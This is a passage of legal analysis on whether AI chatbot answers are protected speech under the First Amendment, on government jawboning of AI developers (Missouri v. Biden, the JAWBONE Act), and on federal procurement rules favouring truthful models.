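The platforms in Moody had written content standards, which their algorithms applied. In a footnote, the majority said it was not addressing feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and follow no independent standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that an algorithm that removes posts supporting a particular position carries out its owner's decision. But she asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and lets it decide which posts qualify. Justice Samuel Alito, also writing separately, questioned whether decisions that an AI system's own programmers cannot explain are as expressive as human ones.

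Barrett did not answer her own question, but Conway relied on it. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the language-model example than like an algorithm enforcing its owner's views.

Two law review articles would answer Barrett's question against developers. Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that when a chatbot produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. He reasons that designers choose a video game's messages, whereas a general-purpose chatbot can produce almost any opinion, including ones its developer has never considered. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy (2025), in *Speech Certainty*, propose a simpler test, under which words are a person's speech only if that person knows what they said when they said it. They argue that developers cannot know exactly what a machine-learning system will produce, so its output is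 not their speech.

Corbin Barthold, a lawyer who wrote *AI + 1A* (2026) for the think tank TechFreedom and has since joined NetChoice, thinks courts should not try to measure human choice at all. He points out that the painter Jackson Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land, and that a librarian does not know every opinion on the shelves. He also cites Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston (1995), in which the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a parade who had admitted nearly everyone without editing their messages. He argues that a human choice anywhere in the process is enough for First Amendment protection if the result is expressive. Developers make many such choices when they select training data and reward some answers over others.

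Austin and Levy's test is hard to reconcile with Moody, because no employee of a platform knows what appears in each user's feed. Barthold's test almost eliminates Barrett's question, because every AI system has a human choice somewhere in its history. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a more moderate position at a Capitol Hill panel in September. She said that some of a developer's choices are expressive but many are not, and that she expects telling them apart to be the difficult part (transcript in NetCaucus, 2026).

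### Users as speakers and listeners

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson accept that developers may have speech rights but think that users' rights probably matter more. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to a newspaper, edits the draft and sends it is speaking, much as a photographer speaks by using a camera. A law that made chatbots refuse to draft letters questioning a vaccine's safety would hinder the letter-writer even if the developer had no speech rights.

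This argument is weaker when the user only asks a question. Salib points out that a chatbot's answer is no more the user's speech than another person's answer would be.

Someone who only asks questions can still rely on the right to receive information. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), a federal law told the Post Office to hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont wanted his copy of the *Peking Review* without asking the government for it. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it burdened Lamont's rights, and did not need to decide whether the Chinese publisher had any.

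The ordinance in Smith v. California (1959) is even closer to an accuracy rule. It made Los Angeles booksellers criminally liable for stocking obscene books, whether or not they knew what the books contained. The Court reasoned that a cautious bookseller would sell only books he had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books he had not inspected. A developer liable for every false answer would have a similar reason to train its model to withhold answers that are probably true.

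In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), the Supreme Court said that listeners can sue over censorship only if they have a concrete, specific connection to the speaker. A chatbot's user has a closer connection to the source than most social media readers do, but a court may still ask who the speaker is.

Barthold answers that listeners have a right to information whatever its source. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) sets out the opposing view, drawing on a 2021 article that compared language models to parrots. On this view, a model's output is not speech because the model combines words according to probability and has no intention to communicate. Salib would give some protection to output that helps people form their own speech, but less than speech itself receives. John Ehrett and Brad Littlejohn, whom Barthold criticises, argue that the founders understood free speech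 as a natural right of human beings. This objection weakens developers' claims more than those of users, who are human.

The listener's claim is the hardest of the three to dismiss when the government wants to control accuracy. The right to receive information exists largely because officials should not decide which ideas people may encounter. A user who cannot get an answer about a disputed medical treatment loses access to the ideas in that answer, whether a person or a machine would have written it.

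### Rulings since Garcia

Columbia Journalism Review reported in July 2026 that courts had still given no definitive guidance on chatbots. Judges' rulings on related technologies have been mixed.

California's SB 976 restricts personalised social media feeds for children unless a parent consents. In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law while lawsuits by Meta, YouTube and TikTok continued. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticises the decision, quotes Davila's finding that the companies' reliance on algorithms to predict users' interests "is not an expressive judgment". Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that the judge treated the feeds as reflecting users' own interests. Barthold lists two 2025 decisions that also relied on Barrett's opinion,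 one by a federal appeals court and one by a North Carolina court.

Other judges have been more protective of speech. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that in December 2025 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against harmful platform designs and algorithms, finding that it probably restricted a substantial amount of protected speech. The Florida case from Moody is also back in the trial court, where Judge Robert Hinkle reaffirmed in June that the First Amendment protects content moderation but sent the case to trial (Masnick, 2026).

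In United States v. Anderegg (August 2026), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects possession at home of AI-generated child sexual abuse material that does not depict a particular child. The court considered itself bound by Supreme Court precedent on private possession of obscene material, and Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports that one judge asked the Supreme Court for new guidance. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* (2026) describes the holding as a narrow one about possession at home. The holding gives a right to the person who has the material, even though a machine generated it, but does not establish that AI developers have one.

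In October an appeals court temporarily blocked Minnesota's ban on AI-generated fake nude images after Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The trial judge had refused to block the law, mainly because xAI sued late and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, 2026). The temporary order does not decide whether the law is constitutional.

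A lawsuit against OpenAI could produce the next ruling on chatbot text. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow has replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct.

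### Accuracy training as editing or engineering

Factuality training has a better claim to protection as editing than many of the other influences on a chatbot's answers. Davila denied protection to feeds that reflected users' tastes, and training on users' ratings can similarly push a model towards telling people what they want to hear. Factuality training applies a standard the developer chose, whether or not users like the answer. This makes it closer to the written content standards in Moody than to the feeds driven by user behaviour, which the majority did not address.

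Some decisions in factuality training are plainly editorial. A developer that gives reference works more weight than internet forums, or tells its model to describe both sides of the dispute over COVID-19's origin, does much the same work as an encyclopedia editor. At the NetCaucus panel, Barthold made a similar claim about how strongly a model should push back when a user is wrong.

Other training choices look more like engineering. A developer expresses no opinion when it fixes a model's arithmetic errors or adjusts the model so that its confidence matches its accuracy. Automated fact-checking is harder to classify. The developer chooses the reference collection, but one model then rewards another without anyone reviewing the individual judgments, which is close to the situation that worried Barrett.

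The same change to a model can be described both as a revision of the company's speech and as a repair to its product. In early 2024, Google's Gemini image generator produced images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings, and Google paused it and made changes. Barthold argues that people were angry because they saw the images as Google's opinions. Google could also describe the changes as a repair to a product that gave inaccurate results.

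Courts have faced a similar problem with printed information. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's errors as product defects. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, like a compass. A chatbot that calculates a drug dose resembles the chart, while one that explains the causes of a war resembles the book. The same model can do both, so a court would have to classify each use rather than the whole model.

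Calling factuality training engineering would not settle the constitutional question, because a law that requires true answers still regulates their content. Barthold notes that books and films are products too, and that the state can regulate an exploding book binding without gaining power over the text.

### What the government could do under each answer

If chatbot answers are not speech, the government could require them to be accurate without meeting strict scrutiny. The rule would usually need only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and the government could use the same power to require chatbots to give false answers or none at all.

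An official who required chatbots to state a falsehood would seldom call it false. Suppose a health department orders chatbots to give its account of a vaccine's side effects, and a new administration later orders the opposite account. At least one account must be wrong, but each administration could say it was protecting public health. Developers would have to retrain their models after the election, and users would have no reliable way to tell whether the answers had changed because of new evidence or only because of the change in government.

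| Rule | If answers are protected speech | If answers are not speech |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for false answers on any subject | Probably fails strict scrutiny | Needs only a rational purpose |
| An order to give the official account of a disputed event | Almost certainly fails | Needs only a rational purpose |
| An order to refuse questions on a political subject | Almost certainly fails | Needs only a rational purpose |
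| Cybersecurity standards unrelated to what the model says | Ordinary regulation | Ordinary regulation |

The third column somewhat overstates the government's freedom. Users would keep their rights in whatever they write with a chatbot's help, and courts can strike down a special burden on the materials that speakers use, as the Supreme Court did with the tax on newspapers' paper and ink. But these protections would require separate arguments, and someone who only wanted an answer might not be able to use them.

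Even if the answers were protected as speech, the laws against fraud and defamation would still apply to developers. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology said at the NetCaucus panel that First Amendment protection has never been absolute. Much of what Garcia wanted, such as age checks and ways to report problems, also concerned the app's design and did not require a court to judge whether an answer was true.

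A court can therefore leave room for liability by finding that a particular answer falls into an unprotected category, without holding that chatbot output is not speech. The difference matters because the Supreme Court said in R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul (1992) that government may not discriminate by viewpoint even within unprotected categories of speech. It may ban libel, for example, but it may not ban only libel that criticises the government. Under that rule, a state could punish fraud committed through a chatbot, but it could not punish only the frauds that contradict its health department.

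## Missouri v. Biden: officials who press companies to correct false content

Government officials can try to change a chatbot's answers without passing a law, by asking its developer. Lawyers use "jawboning" to mean informal government pressure on a private company to change what it says or carries. It is hard to challenge because it often happens in private and the company may prefer to cooperate. The best-known lawsuit over jawboning, Missouri v. Biden, concerned social media posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The case lasted almost four years and ended in a settlement that does not mention AI, but the same complaints helped produce a Senate bill that mentions it explicitly.

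### From the complaint to the Supreme Court

Missouri and Louisiana sued President Joe Biden and many other federal officials in May 2022. Five social media users joined the suit, including Jay Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff, two academics who had opposed lockdowns, and Jill Hines, a Louisiana health activist. According to the *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, the plaintiffs alleged that officials had unlawfully pressed platforms to censor posts about COVID-19, the election and a news report on a laptop belonging to Biden's son Hunter.

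Officials complained that the platforms enforced their existing rules against medical misinformation too weakly. In March 2021 a White House adviser told Facebook that officials were considering their options. That July Biden said platforms were "killing people", and his communications director said the White House was reviewing Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Facebook's dealings with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were friendlier. The company asked the agency whether particular vaccine claims were false and relied on its answers when deciding what to remove. An AI developer would do much the same if it asked a health agency to check the reference collection used by an automated fact-checker.

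In July 2023 Judge Terry Doughty ordered many of the officials to stop encouraging platforms to remove protected speech. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down nine of the order's ten prohibitions and narrowed the tenth to a ban on coercing platforms or "significantly encouraging" them. It concluded that White House officials had probably coerced the platforms. It found that the CDC had made no threats but had probably violated the First Amendment too, because platforms had relied on the agency's judgments to decide what to take down. On that reasoning, an agency could violate the First Amendment just by supplying judgments that a company then chose to enforce.

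The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit 6–3 in Murthy v. Missouri (2024) without deciding whether any official had acted unlawfully. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to sue in federal court. A plaintiff has standing only if the defendant has caused, or is about to cause, an injury that a court order could remedy.

Barrett required a plaintiff to show that a particular official pressed a particular platform to suppress a particular topic, and that the platform then suppressed the plaintiff's posts on that topic. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had started doing so before many of the contacts. Hines had the best evidence, but Facebook had begun acting against her pages before most of its communications with the White House and the CDC. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order about future conduct,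 they also had to show that such injuries were likely to happen again, and by then officials' contacts with the platforms had dwindled.

Barrett also thought Doughty had misread some of the evidence. Doughty had found that Twitter gave the White House a streamlined process for censorship requests, but the emails he cited were about a fake account in the name of Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter had told an official how to report similar impersonations. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought Hines had proved enough to sue and that the officials' pressure on Facebook had been coercive.

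The Fifth Circuit's view of the CDC's advice therefore no longer binds anyone, though the Supreme Court never rejected it on the merits. Doughty let the lawsuit continue, and in November 2024 he allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence of their standing.

Donald Trump returned to office two months later and signed Executive Order 14149, "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship", on his first day. In it, he accused the Biden administration of suppressing speech under the guise of fighting misinformation. The order directed the Attorney General to investigate and barred federal officers from unconstitutionally abridging Americans' speech. This ban added little to the law, because the Constitution already forbade such conduct. The order gives nobody a right to sue, and any later president can revoke it.

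The government now agreed with the plaintiffs. Bhattacharya withdrew from the case when he became director of the National Institutes of Health, one of the defendants, and Kulldorff withdrew when he took a job in the health department. On 23 March 2026 the remaining plaintiffs and the Justice Department agreed to settle.

### What the consent decree forbids

A consent decree is a settlement that a judge can enforce as a court order. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* reports that Doughty signed this one. The decree lasts ten years, so it will bind at least one later administration, which Trump's executive order cannot do.

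Paragraph 21 has attracted the most attention. In it the parties agree that applying a label such as "misinformation" to speech "does not render it constitutionally unprotected", and they quote Justice Kennedy's opinion in Alvarez. They are right about the law, although the state can still punish misinformation that amounts to fraud. But paragraph 21 is one of the decree's general principles, and paragraph 28 lets the court enforce only paragraphs 23 to 27, so an official who only called a post misinformation would not violate the decree.

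The main prohibition, in paragraph 23, bars three agencies from threatening social media companies with punishment to make them remove or demote protected speech. "Punishment" means an adverse legal, regulatory or economic sanction. The agencies are the Surgeon General, the CDC and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had contacted platforms about election posts. They also may not "unilaterally direct or veto" a company's moderation decisions. The ban on threats exempts action that the Constitution, a statute, a regulation or a court order authorises.

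Paragraph 24 of the decree protects most of what the CDC did with Facebook. Officials may give companies information that the companies "are free to use as they wish", and may say publicly or privately that a post is inaccurate, as long as they don't attach a threat. The Fifth Circuit had worried about companies relying too heavily on official advice, but the decree allows that reliance if the company makes the final decision.

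Paragraphs 25 and 26 limit the decree to the plaintiffs' posts on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. For Missouri and Louisiana, that means posts by state agencies and by officials acting in their official capacities. Paragraph 23 does not restrain the White House or the FBI, which the Fifth Circuit had included in its injunction. Only the parties can enforce the decree, and they must first give the agency at least 15 business days to fix the problem. If it does not, the court can declare an unlawful statement void and order the agency to withdraw it, but cannot award damages under the decree.

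The decree does not restrict how the government deals with AI developers. The companies that own the five platforms also build AI models, but nobody could use the decree to challenge a threat about a chatbot's answers, because such a threat would not concern the plaintiffs' posts. The First Amendment Encyclopedia quotes the *Washington Post*'s editorial board praising the settlement as an example for future litigants to cite. They can cite it in argument, but the government admitted no wrongdoing, and another court could treat the decree as merely an agreement between the parties.

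### Where persuasion becomes coercion

An AI developer pressured by officials would have to rely on the First Amendment itself. Officials may try to persuade companies, even forcefully, because stating and defending views is part of governing, but they may not use threats to make companies suppress speech that the government could not ban directly.

The Supreme Court limited officials' power to pressure companies into suppressing speech in Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from objectionable books and magazines. The commission couldn't ban anything, but it sent distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for readers under 18, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it recommended obscenity prosecutions to the state's attorney general. It also gave the lists to local police, and officers visited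 a distributor to ask what he had done about them. The distributor stopped selling the titles, and four publishers sued. The Court treated the commission's actions as censorship because people do not lightly ignore an official's "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

NRA v. Vullo (2024) concerned less direct pressure. After a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, allegedly told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its unrelated violations of insurance law if it stopped doing business with gun groups, particularly the National Rifle Association. The Court unanimously let the NRA's claim proceed, and it did not matter that some of the insurance violations were real. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that officials "cannot attempt to coerce private parties" to punish or suppress disfavoured views.

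Sotomayor considered the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the message mentioned adverse consequences. No single factor is decisive. Even a polite request can be frightening when it comes from a regulator that can fine the company receiving it.

In O'Handley v. Weber (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that California officials did not violate the First Amendment when they reported a tweet to Twitter as misinformation. Rogan O'Handley, a conservative commentator, had tweeted after the 2020 election that fraud was rampant and that California was one of the culprits. A California election office reported the tweet through a portal Twitter had set up for such reports. Twitter labelled the tweet and later suspended his account. The court found that Twitter had applied its own rules and had not become a state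 actor, and that the state's message was lawful because it was a request with no threat behind it.

The same court ruled for Meta in Children's Health Defense v. Meta (2024). The plaintiff, an anti-vaccine group founded by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that Facebook's removal of its posts was state action because the company had worked with the CDC and the White House. The majority said Meta was entitled to believe that vaccines are safe and to run its platform accordingly, even if the government agreed. By the same logic, a developer still makes a private choice when it trains its model on a health agency's facts because it believes them. EFF, which supports limits on jawboning, also stresses that platforms are not state actors and that treating every official communication as unconstitutional would discourage useful exchanges of information.

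A current case has produced a different result. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group that reported sightings of immigration agents in Chicago, and Kreisau Group made Eyes Up, an app for saving videos of the agents' activity. Facebook disabled the group and Apple removed the app. In April 2026, Judge Jorge Alonso found that Attorney General Pamela Bondi and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem, who have both since left office, had probably violated the First Amendment by demanding the removals and hinting that the companies could face prosecution (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Rosado v. Bondi*). The free-speech scholar Clay Calvert notes in *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* (2026) that Trump condemned this kind of conduct on his first day back in office.

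The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* forbids officials to threaten Facebook or to "demand or pressure" it to suppress Rosado's group. That is broader than the Missouri decree, which lets officials press hard as long as they make no threats and leave the decision to the company. Judge Alonso refused to dismiss the case in August. The order is temporary and protects only the people who sued, but it suggests that a judge who has found coercion may also forbid milder pressure from the same officials.

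### The JAWBONE Act

People who prove that officials illegally pressured companies to suppress speech often get little relief. The NRA won at the Supreme Court, but in 2025 an appeals court ended its claims against Vullo because earlier cases had not made it clear enough that her conduct was illegal. Damages are even harder to win from federal officials, since the Supreme Court held in Egbert v. Boule (2022) that the First Amendment does not by itself allow people to sue them for retaliation.

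In June 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a bill to change this. Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026) traces the bill to grievances in both parties, over COVID-19 posts under Biden and the comedian Jimmy Kimmel under Trump. After Kimmel commented on the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, had told broadcasters that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". Cruz compared Carr to a mafioso (Calvert, *The JAWBONE Act*, 2026).

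The U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (S. 4749) would make it unlawful for federal agencies and employees to coerce, or try to coerce, a broadcaster, an online service or an AI provider into taking a "content action". Coercion means taking a "harmful, hostile, or unfavorable action", threatening one or implying that one is possible, when the official is seeking a change in content or a reasonable person would think so. Calvert points out that victims could win even if the company refused to change anything.

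The bill lists eight factors for courts to consider. The first three repeat Sotomayor's concerns about tone, power over the recipient and mention of adverse consequences. Courts would also ask

- whether the message was private or public
- whether it included a disclaimer that it had no legal force
- whether it contained facts that could help the recipient decide
- whether it was meant to help the recipient comply with existing law
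- whether it led the recipient to act against its own policies.

The last factor could matter a good deal for AI. Several developers publish detailed documents on how their models should behave. If an official emailed a developer and its model's answers then changed in a way that contradicted its document, that would be evidence of coercion. If the document already told the model to follow current medical evidence, changing its answers after a correction from the CDC would be consistent with the document.

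The bill's definition of coercion is broader than the Supreme Court's in some respects. A Surgeon General who calls a chatbot dangerous at a press conference, hoping to change its answers, has arguably taken a "hostile" action, yet such criticism normally counts as persuasion under the First Amendment. The bill's findings emphasize the public's interest in hearing the government's views, which would encourage a court to read the definition narrowly. In *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning*, Masnick (2026) calls the bill "not bad", even though he thinks many of the accusations against the Biden administration were misleading or false.

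For an AI system, a content action means "adding, altering, or removing information generated or provided" by the system, or limiting someone's interaction with it. Retraining a model to stop giving an answer should qualify, since it alters what the model generates. The definition for online services also covers changes to a company's moderation policy, but the AI definition has no equivalent. An official who pressed a developer to rewrite its training guidelines could therefore argue that no answer had yet changed, though the bill also covers attempts.

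The bill defines "information" as lawful expression that the First Amendment protects, so a plaintiff would have to establish that the chatbot's answers are protected speech, the question Judge Conway left open in Garcia. According to the bill's findings, providers of "speech-enabling" AI have a right to independent editorial judgement, but Congress cannot settle a constitutional question in a bill's findings. If a court held that chatbot output is not speech, most of the bill's protection for AI answers would disappear.

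Under the bill, an official could not escape liability by showing that he or she believed the speech was unprotected. This rules out the most likely excuse in misinformation cases, that the official thought the claim was false and therefore unprotected. The bill would not apply, however, if the speech was in fact unprotected, for example because it was fraudulent.

The bill as introduced made three exceptions, and the official had to prove that one applied. They covered lawful investigations and enforcement under federal or state law, if these did not violate the First Amendment, actions under a warrant, and directions about the government's official use of a system. An agency could therefore tell a developer how to configure the chatbot that its staff use, although contract terms raise separate constitutional questions.

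Roll Call's *Push to restrict 'jawboning' advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026) reports that the Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 16 September by 18 votes to 10, with three Democrats joining the Republicans. The committee adopted Cruz's substitute text, which limits the enforcement exception to federal law. An official who pressed a company to obey a state law could no longer rely on the exception.

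Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the exception does little for AI because there are no federal AI standards to enforce. She said an Energy Department employee who asks a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium could face a lawsuit. A bare request would probably not amount to coercion under the bill's definition, and existing law already restricts some nuclear information. But an employee whose department has power over the company might decide not to make the request rather than risk a court case. Cantwell's amendment, which she said would have removed references to communications with AI providers, failed 15 to 13. Cruz disagreed with her reading but promised to work with her on the AI provisions.

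Cruz also promised a vote at the committee's next meeting on a related bill by Senator Eric Schmitt. The bill would remove Section 230 protection from platforms that base content decisions on government communications, with exceptions for law enforcement and national security. It would penalise the company rather than the official, even if the official had only offered a correction and the company agreed with it, so a platform would be safer ignoring accurate information from the government.

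In *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute urged the Senate to pass the JAWBONE Act quickly. The committee's vote allows the full Senate to consider the bill, but it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. The bill would not apply to state officials, including Missouri's attorney general, whose office wrote to AI companies in 2025 about their chatbots' answers.

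### A health agency's list of false answers

Suppose the CDC tests a popular chatbot and finds twelve answers about vaccines that it considers false. It emails the developer a list of the answers, with corrections and links to studies, but doesn't ask the developer to do anything.

This is lawful persuasion. The list resembles the one in Bantam Books, but the CDC has not sent police officers to the developer or mentioned prosecutors. The developer can check the studies, accept nine corrections and reject three. That freedom is valuable because official lists can be wrong. In November 2025 the CDC changed its website to describe "vaccines do not cause autism" as "not an evidence-based claim", contradicting the major studies on the question. If that were one of the twelve corrections, the developer could leave its model unchanged.

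In a second version of the email, the CDC asks the developer to retrain the model by the end of the month and report back. This still appears lawful under O'Handley, because the Constitution allows officials to make requests, but the deadline makes the email sound more like an order. The same words would be more intimidating from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates some medical software, than from the CDC, which does not regulate AI companies. Weekly reminders would also strengthen a claim of coercion.

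Cooperating too closely with the CDC could turn the developer's own decisions into state action. If the developer let the CDC write the new answers and approve the retrained model before release, a court might find that the two had acted jointly.

In the third version, the CDC adds that it hopes to resolve the matter "without involving our colleagues at the Federal Trade Commission". This is probably unconstitutional. The CDC cannot fine the developer, but Rhode Island's commission could not prosecute booksellers either. The CDC could not defend the email by showing that the developer ignored it or that all twelve answers are false, since falsity alone does not remove First Amendment protection. If the FTC had a genuine case for deception, it could investigate, but the CDC still could not offer to hold off that investigation in return for different answers about vaccines.

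| Email | First Amendment | JAWBONE Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|
| List with sources | Lawful | Lawful |
| List and a request to retrain | Probably lawful, unless the context implies a penalty | Probably lawful, depending on the eight factors |
| List, request and a hint of investigation | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful, unless part of a lawful federal investigation |

The table assumes that the chatbot's answers are protected speech. The Missouri decree would not apply to any of the three emails, although its paragraph 24 makes a similar distinction between sharing information and making threats.

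### Who could sue over retraining

The developer could sue over the third email because it received the threat and would have to pay for retraining. But companies under pressure often give in. The distributor in Bantam Books stopped selling the books, the insurers in Vullo dropped the NRA, and Apple and Facebook removed what officials wanted removed. The publishers, the NRA, Rosado and the maker of Eyes Up brought the lawsuits instead. All of them could point to something of their own that the company had stopped selling, insuring or hosting.

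Retraining a model rarely produces a plaintiff of that kind. Someone whose Facebook post is deleted knows what was removed and roughly when, but a developer who retrains a model adjusts numbers that affect millions of possible answers, most of which nobody has asked for yet. The people whose writing the model learned its old answers from could not show that it had repeated their speech in particular, and their articles would still be online.

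A chatbot user could claim to have lost the chance to receive information. The plaintiffs in Murthy similarly argued that they had a right to hear from people the platforms had silenced. Barrett rejected that argument as far too broad because it would let almost any social media user sue over anyone's censorship. A chatbot user would need a concrete connection to a speaker, and after Garcia it is unclear whether there is a speaker.

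Causation would also be hard to prove. Developers update their models often and for many reasons, and a model can give different answers to the same question. If a chatbot stopped saying that a vaccine causes a certain side effect, the CDC's email might explain the change, but so might a new study, a better fact-checker or a stricter training penalty for guessing. The plaintiffs in Murthy lost because the platforms had independent reasons for removing posts, and a developer's ordinary interest in accuracy would be an even more plausible independent reason.

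Even if a user proved all this and a court ordered the CDC to stop threatening the developer, the developer could keep the retrained model because it would not be a defendant. By then, the developer might sincerely believe that the new answers are right.

A few plaintiffs would have better prospects. A doctor might regularly use a chatbot to draft leaflets on vaccine side effects and keep dated copies. If the model refused to help the day after an official boasted of pressing the developer, the doctor would have lost help with identifiable speech. A website publisher would have an even simpler case if the CDC threatened a developer into blocking the publisher's site from the chatbot's search results. That would resemble Apple's removal of Eyes Up, because a named source would have disappeared from a service. Pressure on retrieval is therefore easier to challenge than pressure on training,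 even if both change the same answer.

AI also offers a kind of evidence that the Murthy plaintiffs lacked. A developer that keeps its old models can ask the versions from before and after the email the same questions, and its training records may show who asked for the change. A plaintiff would need access to those records before a judge dismissed the case. The JAWBONE Act would let judges allow 30 days of evidence-gathering at that stage and extend that period once by up to 30 days.

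The bill would also expose requests that now stay private. At least every 120 days, agencies would have to report their communications with AI providers about content. A public website would summarise those communications and identify every request for a content action. The CDC's first two emails would probably appear there even though they were lawful. A user who noticed a change in a model's answers could look for a request from the same month.

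Cruz said the bill would give standing to people whose speech the government had harmed. Congress can create a right to sue, but the Supreme Court held in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021) that a plaintiff must still have suffered a concrete injury. The bill would also let state attorneys general sue on behalf of their residents, which would help people who cannot afford a lawyer. Defendants would challenge those suits, because the Court repeated in Murthy its rule that states generally cannot sue the federal government as their citizens' representatives. An attorney general would still have to find residents whom the retraining had injured.

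## Federal contracts, grants and benchmarks that favour truthful models

A federal agency may not threaten a developer over its chatbot's answers, but it can decline to buy the chatbot. In July 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to use that power to favour accurate models. The government has much more freedom over content when it buys a model than when it regulates one, but that freedom shrinks when it uses the contract to control what the vendor's other models tell the public.

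### The order and the budget office's memo

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Trump, 2025) directed agencies to buy only language models that comply with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be nonpartisan and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

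Executive Order 14319 doesn't explain how to measure truthfulness, which could mean accuracy or honesty. It also sets no penalty for wrong answers, so an agency could buy either Claude Opus 5.5, which gives more right answers, or Gemini 4 Carbon, which gives fewer wrong ones, and say it had chosen the truth-seeking model.

In December 2025, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, gave agencies their instructions in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo covers every language model an agency buys, but it exempts national security systems and free open-source models, while encouraging agencies to apply the principles to both. It sets no minimum score for accuracy and relies on vendors' documents.

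| What the vendor discloses | When | What an agency could learn about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Always | Which uses the developer considers unsuitable |
| Model, system or data card | Always | How training worked, known risks and test scores |
| User guides and a channel for complaints | Always | How to use the model well and report bad answers |
| Training steps that affect factuality | If the agency asks | How the developer tries to make answers accurate |
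| System prompts | If the agency asks | What the model does when evidence is incomplete or disputed |
| Results of tests for bias, honesty or accuracy | If the agency asks | How the model handles ambiguous and straightforward questions |
| Changes made to comply with state or foreign rules | If the agency asks | Whether another government has influenced the answers |

Agencies must write these requirements into new contracts. Where practicable, they should also add them to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them. Contracts should also call the requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that an agency can dismiss a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. Under Trump's order, the dismissed vendor pays the cost of removing its model. The word "material" also adds a risk for vendors, because under the False Claims Act a contractor that knowingly misleads the government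 about something material to payment can owe three times the government's loss.

Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and create a way for staff to report answers that violate the principles. His memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### How agencies have applied the principles

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, turned the principles into a proposed standard contract clause. It published a draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and a revised version in June. The law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* compares the two. The March draft required contractors to "make commercial efforts to ensure" that a model complied, but the June draft required them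 to ensure it.

No developer can honestly promise that, because training reduces a model's errors without eliminating them. If a contract requires a model to be truthful without setting an acceptable error rate, every vendor will eventually break it, and officials can choose which vendors to pursue. Justice Breyer worried about the same kind of selective enforcement in Alvarez. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft did limit the damage to vendors by capping what they could owe for removing a model and requiring written notice and a chance to fix the problem before dismissal.

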